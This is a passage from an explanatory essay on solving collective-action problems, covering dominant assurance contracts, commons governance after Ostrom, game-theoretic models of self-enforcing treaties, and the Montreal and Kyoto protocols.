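An ordinary assurance contract protects people from contributing to a project that fails, but may give them little reason to sign. Suppose a contractor will build the levee for $10,000, but only if all ten households sign up to pay $1,000 each. A household that expects a neighbour to refuse has nothing to gain or lose by signing. If signing requires a walk to the town hall, the household would rather stay home, so nobody signs if every household expects another to refuse.

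The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed adding a bonus. An entrepreneur offers everyone a contract. If fewer than K people sign, the entrepreneur pays each signer a bonus of F. If K or more sign, each signer pays S and the entrepreneur provides the good. Here is what one household gains when K is 10, S is $1,000 and F is $50.

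| | At least one other household refuses | All nine others sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | $50 | $2,000 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so the household doesn't have to guess what the others will do. Economists call such a choice dominant, and Tabarrok named the arrangement a dominant assurance contract. The bonus only has to be worth more than the trouble of signing, and the entrepreneur never pays it if everybody signs. An entrepreneur without competitors could charge each household almost $3,000, but Tabarrok expected competition to bring the price down to $1,000.

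Signing is dominant here because the levee needs every household to contribute. If any eight households were enough, at $1,250 each, a household that expected eight others to sign would save $1,250 by refusing. If all ten signed with the same probability, the contract would succeed 67 per cent of the time without a bonus and only 73 per cent of the time with a $500 bonus. The bonus is more useful for ruling out the outcome where nobody signs, because anyone who expected that outcome would sign to collect the money.

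Designing a contract is even harder when the entrepreneur doesn't know who cares about the good. Tabarrok considered a large group whose members value it at anything from zero to some maximum, with every amount equally likely. The most profitable contract requires about half of them to sign, and it succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to make.

The entrepreneur's expected profit depends on the chance that exactly K people sign, in which case every signer is pivotal. This chance shrinks as the group grows. A forum post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, concludes that profit therefore grows only with the square root of the number of people. If people value the good at up to $100 each, it is worth about $500,000 to a group of 10,000, but by Tabarrok's formula the entrepreneur can expect to collect at most about $2,000. According to the post, such contracts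 are unlikely to raise much money unless the entrepreneur can identify many people who all value the good above some minimum.

### Two minutes to raise 300 dollars

Small groups do benefit from bonuses in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, gave groups of ten students two minutes to fund a project costing 300 experimental dollars. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each player, who knew only their own value. Players could pledge as often as they liked and watch the total rise. If the group fell short, players got their money back and, on some projects, a bonus of 20 per cent of what they had pledged.

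| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall in failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| On all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| On pledges in the first minute only | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost less. It cost about 13 experimental dollars per project, counting successful projects, which paid no bonus, compared with about 21 when all pledges qualified. When players could earn the bonus at any time, many waited until the last few seconds to pledge, which left no time to make up a shortfall.

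Even with bonuses, at least a third of the projects failed, although every project was worth at least 469 to its group. Somebody must also be willing to risk the bonus money. An organiser with a weak project is more likely to have to pay the bonuses, so offering them may be a sign of a strong project. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025), in *Signaling Quality*, show that organisers with strong projects are more likely to offer bonuses, which can reassure people about the project.

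The same economists also tested bonuses on a problem in property development. A developer may need several neighbouring owners to sell, but each owner hopes to get more by holding out. In the experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others agreed. By the second half of the sessions, groups with the bonus reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often as groups without it.

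### Twenty thousand signatures

Unlike these experiments, the Free State Project could not hold people to their pledges. Jason Sorens, then a graduate student, founded it in 2001 to gather American libertarians in one small state. Signers pledged to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. According to *When it began, ‘I had no idea what it would look like’* (Kitch, 2021), Sorens had calculated that 20,000 migrants would be enough to take over the government of a state with fewer than a million people.

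The project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016. By September 2017 about 2,000 people had moved, according to InsideSources, and Sorens said he did not expect everyone who had signed to come. In March 2026, five years after the deadline, the Concord Monitor reported the organisation's estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved since the project began. That is 30 to 50 per cent of the number who signed, though some of those who moved may never have signed.

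An assurance contract can reassure a signer only if the other signers will keep their word. Signing this one was free and breaking it carried no penalty, while moving could mean finding a new job and leaving friends behind. A deposit that signers lost if they didn't move would have made the pledges more reliable but reduced their number. Without a deposit, an organiser who expects 30 to 50 per cent of signers to move needs 40,000 to 67,000 signatures to get 20,000 migrants.

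The project has gained influence anyway. Morrison (2026) reports in *The Next Generation's Fight Over New Hampshire's Libertarian Project* that a libertarian group gives 166 of the state's 400 representatives a grade of 85 per cent or higher, and that the House majority leader, who moved from Ohio in 2010, has close links to the movement. Many of the 166 never migrated, so the figure is weak evidence of what the migrants achieved. But it suggests that 20,000 was a guess rather than a threshold, and that a few thousand activists could be useful to one another without the rest of the 20,000.

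### Making it costly to stay out

A household that expects six others to build the levee doesn't contribute because it wants to save $1,000, not because it doubts that they will build it. A $1,000 tax on every household removes that saving, since each owes the money whether or not it claims to want a levee. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) recalls the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 argument that people gain by understating what a public good is worth to them, so no decentralised price system can supply the right amount. A tax raises the money, but the government still doesn't know what the levee is worth to each household and may build one that costs more than it is worth.

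A fine works only if the village can catch offenders. If it catches a fraction d of the households that stay home and fines them f dollars each, staying home stops paying when

d × f > $1,000

A village that catches half of them must therefore set a fine above $2,000. Someone also has to keep watch, and since every household benefits whoever does it, each would rather leave it to another.

Private rewards, such as the journal and legal help in Olson's medical association, make punishment unnecessary. But suppose members pay $500 a year, of which $100 goes on lobbying. A rival could offer the same journal and legal help for $400. The association can keep lobbying only if it offers something rivals can't copy, as a group of states can when it controls access to its own markets.

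People will sometimes pay to punish free riders even when they get nothing back. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), an experiment with 240 students in groups of four. Each round, players received 20 points to keep or contribute to a common pot, which returned 0.4 points to every group member for each point contributed. Keeping all 20 therefore left a player 12 points better off than contributing them. After seeing what everyone had given, players could spend one point to take three from another player, so four points spent on punishing a free rider wiped out the gain.

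The groups changed every round and no two players met twice, so when a player paid to punish someone, any change in that person's behaviour could benefit only others. Even so, 84 per cent of players punished somebody at least once. In the last round with punishment, 78 per cent of players gave at least 15 of their 20 points, while 59 per cent gave nothing in the last round without it.

Punishment helps less when people use it against generous contributors. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that players in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, often punished others who had given more than the punishers themselves. Cooperation was lower where this was common.

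### Counting cows in Törbel

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described communities that had managed shared resources for centuries. Her work challenged the assumption, held by many scholars until the 1980s, that people who shared a pasture or a fishery would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took over.

One of them is Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents formed an association in 1483 to manage their common land. A rule from 1517 forbids any family to send more cows to the summer pasture than it can feed through the winter. The cows go up the mountain together, and someone counts them immediately because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. A local official fines families that exceed their limit and keeps half of each fine.

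The count takes almost no extra work because the villagers need it anyway to divide the cheese, and the official has a private reason to do a job that benefits everyone. Ostrom also stressed that a rule works only if it is common knowledge and people expect others to watch for and punish violations. An unwritten custom may meet this standard even when an unenforced law does not.

The long-lasting communities had no specific rules in common, so Ostrom proposed eight broader design principles. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked these principles against 91 studies. Many of the studies described particular communities in enough detail to use as cases, giving 77 in all. The review also split three of the principles in two. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each condition, leaving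 out cases with unclear information.

| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
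| Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes cheaply and locally | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups belong to larger organisations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

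The strongest result concerns whom the monitors answer to. Cox and colleagues cite a comparison of two forests in Nepal with paid guards. In one, households paid the guards themselves and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no say, and people were cutting too much timber by the end of the study.

These are correlations, and in some cases cause and effect may be reversed. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards after the damage had started. Researchers who admire Ostrom might also look harder for her principles in places that succeed, but studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as well as studies that set out to test them. Critics objected most often to the requirement for clear boundaries, which doesn't suit herders who negotiate access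 to each other's land from season to season.

### From villages to nations

Ostrom limited her book to resources that lay within one country and had 50 to 15,000 users who depended heavily on them. Those users had more to gain from policing each other than the beneficiaries of a public good, such as a levee, do. An extra cow on a shared pasture leaves less grass for other families' cows, but a household protected by a levee doesn't make its neighbour any less safe.

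Members of small communities can often monitor each other easily. In one Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land at a time, so everybody can see who is taking water. Countries don't take turns using the atmosphere, so they can't monitor each other this way. They also can't keep each other's smoke out of the air the way a village can keep outsiders off its pasture.

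Ostrom proposed managing large groups by nesting small groups inside them. A million people might form a thousand groups of a thousand, each of which can watch its own members. But each group would still gain if the other 999 did the work. Nesting reduces a problem with a million parties to one with a thousand, but it does not remove the temptation to free ride. Nesting also has some of the weakest support in the review.

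In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues acknowledged that global problems involve more people with less in common, that countries usually have to agree unanimously, and that there is only one planet to experiment on. Her cases show that thousands of people can enforce rules on themselves if they can see what others take and cannot easily leave, but they are much weaker evidence about what nations can do.

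### Bringing down the cost

Reducing the cost of taking part can work where enforcement is impossible. When a week's work on the levee costs $1,000 and all ten households are equally likely to work, nobody does, because the chance that one household's work decides whether the levee gets built never exceeds the one third needed to make the work worthwhile. If better tools cut the job to half a week, at a cost of $500, that chance has to exceed only one sixth. In the best outcome where all households behave alike, each then works about 70 per cent of the time and the village gets its levee 86 per cent of the time. If the work paid for itself, each household would have reason to do it whatever its neighbours did.

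An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it, such as the smoke from a neighbour's chimney. Economists usually recommend taxes, subsidies or bargaining to deal with externalities. The EA Forum essay *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination* argues that the harm normally subsides only after somebody invents a way to make the better choice cheap or privately worthwhile.

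The essay's main example is Pittsburgh, where coal smoke blackened buildings and killed people in the first half of the twentieth century. Campaigners won a smoke law in 1941, but the city put off enforcing it until 1947 because of the war, and made concessions to industry. Meanwhile, electric lamps replaced coal gas, diesel locomotives replaced steam engines, and a new pipeline brought natural gas. The essay quotes Joel Tarr and Karen Clay of Carnegie Mellon University, who credit the switch to natural gas, rather than public policy, with the city's first period of clean air.

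This isn't conclusive, because some households may have switched to gas to comply with the law. But heavy smoke was already becoming less frequent before 1941, which favours the essay's account. Its other argument does not depend on the dates. In 1905, even perfect coordination would have left Pittsburgh to choose between dirty air and too little energy. Gas gave the city both cleaner air and more energy.

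The essay offers leaded petrol as a counterexample. Drivers had little reason to avoid lead, because nearly all the harm fell on other people. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, need unleaded fuel, but cars were fitted with them only because of government emissions rules. Electric cars might have solved the problem without such rules, but only after decades more of lead pollution. Cars were themselves a technical solution to an earlier externality, horse manure. In 1900, Manhattan had 130,000 horses, each producing 45 pounds of manure a day.

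Commenters replied that new technology often depends on coordination. Solar panels became cheap after decades of publicly funded research and subsidies, and countries did not stop using ozone-damaging chemicals merely because substitutes existed. Another asked what justified the word "most" in the title, and no one cited a systematic count. The examples therefore show that technology can solve such problems, but not how often it does.

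Inventing a technology usually requires fewer participants than changing everyone's behaviour. A few governments can fund research that later makes a clean fuel the cheapest choice for billions of people. These governments may still try to free ride on each other's research budgets, but they no longer have to persuade each of those people to make a sacrifice.

### Machines that bargain and inspect

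Technology can also reduce organising costs. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes several tools that AI might make possible, including these three.

In automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates then deal with a neutral mediator, which searches for a bargain that everyone would accept and can use private information without passing it on.

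In AI arbitration, the parties agree in advance to let an AI system settle any dispute. It gathers documents, questions both sides, explains its decision and releases the money they placed in escrow. Either party can pay to appeal to a human. A cheap service of this kind could have held deposits from the Free State Project's signers and judged which of them had moved.

Confidential monitoring would let one organisation prove to another that it is keeping their agreement without sharing its files. An AI auditor would read the files, report only on questions that both organisations had approved, and then delete its copy. This could raise the chance of detecting cheating where secrecy now rules out inspection.

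None of these tools would remove every obstacle to a bargain. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading even a perfect mediator, and Dixit and Olson's households would skip a meeting even if attending took no time or money. Forethought believes that current systems can help groups discuss a decision, but that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiations need, or an arbitrator whose neutrality the parties can verify.

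The test that Forethought cites involved group discussion, the easiest of these tasks. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) used the opinions of people in small groups to draft statements that they might all endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging, but endorsing a statement is much easier than agreeing to pay for something.

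Forethought also warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. It expects carefully chosen versions to do more good than harm, but considers the question open. Confidential monitoring is a particular worry because cartels have free riders too. Each member gains by secretly undercutting the agreed price, which is one reason cartels often collapse. An auditor that checked every member's sales without revealing them would help hold the cartel together, at its customers' expense.

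## Agreements between states

No authority stands above states to enforce the treaties they sign. Cartel members have a similar problem, because their agreement is illegal and they cannot go to court when one of them cheats. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the most basic principle of international law is that nothing can legally bind a state without its consent. Nobody can tax a country that refuses to sign a climate treaty the way a government can tax a household that doesn't want a levee.

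A treaty has to be self-enforcing. It will last only if no state gains by staying out and no member gains by breaking it.

### A hundred and fifty states

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) worked out how many states such a treaty can keep as members. In the simplest version of his model, all n states are alike, and each either cooperates or doesn't. Cooperating lowers a state's own payoff by c and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by d. Since c is greater than d, no state would cooperate alone.

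If k states sign a treaty and cooperate, each gains kd − c. This is above zero only if k is greater than c/d, so a smaller group does no better than if it did nothing. Suppose c is 4 and d is 3. One state acting alone would lose 1, but two acting together gain 2 each. If either leaves, the other stops too and both get nothing, so neither leaves. A third state would gain 5 by joining, but it already gets 6 from the other two without cooperating, so it stays out, as does every other state. If the states decide in turn, the last two sign, because all the others have already refused.

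In general, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number greater than c/d. All n states will sign only if the other n − 1 would have no reason to continue when one left, which means

(n − 1)d ≤ c, or n ≤ (c + d)/d

The table applies this to two treaties in a world of 150 states.

| | Expensive treaty | Cheap treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each state that cooperates (c) | 149 | 4 |
| Benefit it gives every state (d) | 1 | 3 |
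| Total cost if all 150 cooperate | 22,350 | 600 |
| Gain to each state if all 150 cooperate | 1 | 446 |
| Number of states that sign | 150 | 2 |
| Gain to all 150 states together | 150 | 892 |

All 150 states sign the expensive treaty because each of them is pivotal, although by the product rule universal cooperation should be far easier under the cheap one. If one state left the expensive treaty, the other 149 would each be paying 149 for a benefit of 149, and would have no reason to continue. If all 150 had signed the cheap treaty and one left, the others would still gain 443 each by continuing, so the state that left would save the cost and lose almost nothing.

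A higher cost can therefore make a broad agreement more stable, but it also makes the agreement less worthwhile. When Barrett's condition holds for 150 states, c is at least 149 times d and no state gains more than d, so the profit from cooperating is at most 1/149 of the cost, or about 0.7 per cent. Even with only two signatories, the lower-cost treaty does the world nearly six times as much good as the higher-cost one.

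As the cost c rises, participation first falls sharply and then recovers. If d is 3 and c is below 3, all 150 states act without a treaty. When c is just above 3, only two states sign. The number of signatories then rises with the cost, reaching 150 when c is 447. Above 450, cooperation isn't worthwhile even if every state takes part.

### Why the others would forgive

States deal with each other repeatedly, and standard game theory implies that patient players can sustain cooperation in a group of any size by threatening to stop cooperating for good if anyone cheats. Barrett objected that states can always renegotiate. After one state had cheated, all of them would rather restart the agreement than carry out the threat, so the threat would not deter a state that expected this.

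He therefore looked for a punishment that the other states would actually want to carry out. Under a strategy called Getting-Even, a state that cheats for one round must make amends by cooperating for a round while nobody else does. The others get d each during that round, compared with nd − c if they forgive the cheat immediately. They will punish only if

d ≥ nd − c

which gives the same limit on n as before. Under the expensive treaty, punishing and forgiving are both worth 1 to each of the other states. Under the cheap treaty, punishing is worth 3 and forgiving is worth 446. Barrett also considered having only some of the states punish the cheat, but found that this could not sustain full cooperation in a larger group.

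The argument assumes that governments punish only when doing so benefits them. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to punish free riders they would never meet again, and governments equally willing to punish at their own expense could sustain larger agreements. But the students could direct their punishment at one person. A government that resumes polluting to punish a defector also harms itself and every state that complied with the agreement.

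Many treaties contain a minimum participation clause, which delays their entry into force until a certain number of states have ratified them. This resembles an assurance contract, but requiring all 150 states to ratify the cheap treaty would not make every state pivotal. If 149 had ratified, they would each gain 443 by dropping the clause and going ahead, so the last state could safely refuse. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, and suggests that the clauses usually help states to coordinate rather than deter free riding.

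### When costs rise in steps

Barrett's model leaves out differences between states, and its conclusion also depends on how the cost of cutting pollution rises. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, studied states that choose how much to cut pollution and would make some cuts even without a treaty. If the cost of each further cut rises at a steady or increasing rate, and benefits are proportional to total cuts, a stable treaty never has more than three members. Karp and Simon proved that if that cost rises unevenly, as it may when a country has several technologies to choose from, a stable treaty can have any number of members, even if the gains are large.

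Suppose each of 100 states can take a cheap measure that costs it 1.5 and an expensive one that costs it 99.2. Each time a state takes either measure, every state gains 1. If all 100 take both, each has a net gain of 99.3. If one state leaves, the other 99 abandon the expensive measure, which would now cost each of them 99.2 and return only 99. They keep the cheap one, so the state that left gains 99 at no cost. This is less than the 99.3 it would gain by staying, so it prefers to stay.

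The cheap measure produces nearly all the gain, but the expensive one keeps the treaty stable. However, the example works only if the expensive measure costs between 99 and 99.5. A treaty between two states would also be stable, so the states would still have to coordinate on the larger one. Large agreements are therefore possible in such models but far from assured. Karp and Simon also cite laboratory experiments that moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest game.

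### Penalties for outsiders

A state can charge different countries different tariffs, but it cannot pollute more towards one country and less towards another. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses this difference to distinguish between treaties whose benefits members can withhold from outsiders and treaties whose benefits they cannot. Linking a public good to trade lets members punish free riders specifically. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riding on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such threat.

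In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would agree on a target carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, small tariffs were enough to sustain a large club that made substantial emissions cuts.

A small penalty could have such a large effect on the cheap treaty because joining costs a state only 1 on balance. The state pays 4 but gets 3 back from its own cooperation. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes joining worthwhile whatever the others do, so all 150 states sign and each gains 446. The expensive treaty would need a penalty above 148 to have the same effect.

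The penalty for staying outside the club may depend on how many members impose it. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.02, an outsider has reason to join only once the club has more than 50 members. A smaller club could shrink back to two, so it matters who the founders are. A few large markets might be enough to give outsiders a reason to join.

Members must also be willing to charge the tariff, which raises prices for their own consumers and may provoke retaliation. A large importer can still gain overall if foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. A penalty can also hold a harmful agreement together. If cooperating cost 500 instead of 4, with the same benefit of 3, each of the 150 states would lose 50 if all cooperated, but a penalty above 497 would still keep them in the club.

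### Whether states keep their word

In Barrett's model, the most harm a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left the treaty. A threat strong enough to keep states in is therefore also strong enough to make them comply. Other scholars disagree about whether compliance requires threats.

Chayes and Chayes give three reasons to expect states to keep their treaties. Officials have limited time, and following an existing rule is easier than weighing its pros and cons again. States negotiate for years over terms they can accept, and may change their view of their own interests along the way. Governments also feel obliged to obey the law, as people do. Chayes and Chayes think violations often result from unclear wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances rather than deliberate cheating. On this view, clarification and technical help are usually more useful than sanctions,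 which are costly and hard to organise.

They treat this tendency to comply as a working assumption because they think nobody can measure the overall level of compliance. For example, they ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally complied with treaties but argued that they did so because most treaties required little. They compared states to school orchestras whose rehearsal time has been cut, which may make no more mistakes than before, but only because they have switched to easier music. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its depth, which they defined as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

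In one illustration of the problem, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. The threat of returning to full tariffs for two rounds can sustain a 5 per cent reduction. But even the threat of a permanent return sustains a reduction of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the cuts deepen.

According to a footnote in Chayes and Chayes's article, members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

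Oil tanker regulation offers some support to both sides. From 1954, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were often between three and thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied despite the expense. Equipment is easier to inspect than discharges in mid-ocean, so transparency clearly helped. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues argue that inspection would have achieved much less without this threat.

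They also point out that enforcement grew stronger as trade agreements deepened. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country could veto a ruling against it. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced that system in 1995, a ruling stands unless all members agree to reject it. The timing fits their theory, though it doesn't prove that tougher enforcement made the deeper agreement possible.

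Leaders may prefer weak enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders want penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating, but low enough that they can still break the rules when a powerful domestic industry demands protection. The researchers also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They emphasise enforcement because policymakers know more about how to use it.

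### Whether breadth costs depth

On Harack's cooperation frontier, a treaty with more members has to require less of them. Gilligan argues that this trade-off follows from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If a reluctant state has to cut its pollution to the same level as everyone else, the others must settle for a level that it will accept. A treaty that sets a separate limit for each state can give the reluctant state a weak limit without weakening the limits for the rest.

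In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each like to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would like to emit 2. Each state wants the others to emit nothing. One of the four proposes the terms of the agreement.

| Emissions | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the next three states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
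| Total | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Including the reluctant state leads three of the others to cut more, because they will give up more in return for its cut. But the reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from cuts it didn't help make. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that the treaty needs the consent of every state invited to join, so a refusal only prolongs the talks. He acknowledges this limitation. By his figures, the other four would rather have a treaty among themselves than none, so the reluctant state might reasonably expect them to go ahead without it. His result shows that a broad treaty need not be shallow, but it doesn't show that reluctant states will join one.

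Some agreements require a single policy. Countries that share a currency, for example, must share a money supply. European governments debated whether the most committed countries should adopt the euro before the rest.

Research on the trade-off between breadth and depth has not produced a simple answer. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the more varied preferences of larger groups create the trade-off when several states first negotiate a trade agreement, but not in follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions, so a single trade-off is too simple. Duration may matter too, since narrow, deep agreements outlast broad, shallow ones in the model in *A dynamic analysis of international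 environmental agreements under partial cooperation*.

### What 224 studies found

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a 2022 review in which they and their colleagues collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall.

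Contrary to what one would expect, the GATT was associated with less child labour and the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child with more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

Outside trade and finance, the review compared four features of treaty design and found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. This supports the view of Downs and colleagues, as does the success of trade treaties, whose members can withdraw benefits from a country that cheats. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators had to water them down to reach consensus, though the evidence for this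 is only suggestive.

Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, a finding closer to the view of Chayes and Chayes. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour through social pressure before any legal obligation begins. But governments may also sign after deciding to change their policies, in which case less of the change is due to the treaty.

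The finding about enforcement is more convincing because the researchers' published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement and the number of countries among the comparisons they planned to make. However, to put very different studies on a common scale, the researchers converted the results to Z-statistics, which usually divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A study with a lot of data can therefore score highly even if the effect is small. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties may have shown no benefit because nobody had studied them rigorously enough.

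Quantitative studies of human rights treaties are particularly controversial. *Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties* notes that case studies, which follow how activists use these treaties in their own countries, are less systematic but tend to find more positive effects.

The problem that Downs and colleagues illustrated with the orchestras also applies to the review, because states choose which treaties to write and sign. They may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding sanctions to other treaties might reduce the number of signatories more than it improves compliance.

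## Six global efforts compared

Governments have tried to protect the ozone layer and the climate, to eradicate smallpox and polio, and to save fur seals and whales. The problems in each pair look alike, but the results have been very different. Averages over dozens of treaties cannot explain such differences.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Its members later agreed to end CFC use by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

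The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided those countries accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the gases it covered. Few companies made these gases. DuPont, an American firm that made about a quarter of them, was developing substitutes and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared the American government's estimates for the Montreal Protocol with those the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer made for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

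| | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cutting CFCs without any other country | $21 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $325 billion | $12 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent on ozone even if nobody else had acted. In Barrett's model, a country in that position needs no treaty. The estimates are open to dispute, because most of the ozone benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades, and many economists now put the damage from climate change much higher than Nordhaus and Boyer did. But the gap between the two protocols is so wide that it would remain even if both estimates had large errors.

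Poorer countries had less reason to join. They used few CFCs, and China and India expected to need millions of new refrigerators. Rich countries gave them ten extra years to comply and, in 1990, set up a fund to cover their costs. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. The fund still operates. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

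Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs with members and risked losing export markets for products that contained the gases. The more countries joined, the more trade an outsider stood to lose. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that every country eventually signed. Because they all did, and members rarely had to carry out the threat of trade restrictions, it is hard to tell how many countries signed because of it.

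Air measurements can reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase, and perhaps more, to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. However, the monitoring network has gaps. Delegates in Kigali discussed an unexplained difference between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, but could not agree on how to set up more stations.

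Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The concentration of these substances high above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

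A single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the larger loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

A loophole that exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials may matter more. Negotiators included it in the protocol because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that such emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that the emissions and debris from spacecraft could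 together delay it by up to a decade.

### Climate

Nobody had a cheap substitute for coal, oil and gas when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol committed industrialised countries to bring their emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty of that kind, and President Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001.

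The treaty then could not take effect without Russia, because the countries that ratified had to account for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's emissions. Russia joined in 2004 at little cost, because its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, leaving it with spare permits it could hope to sell.

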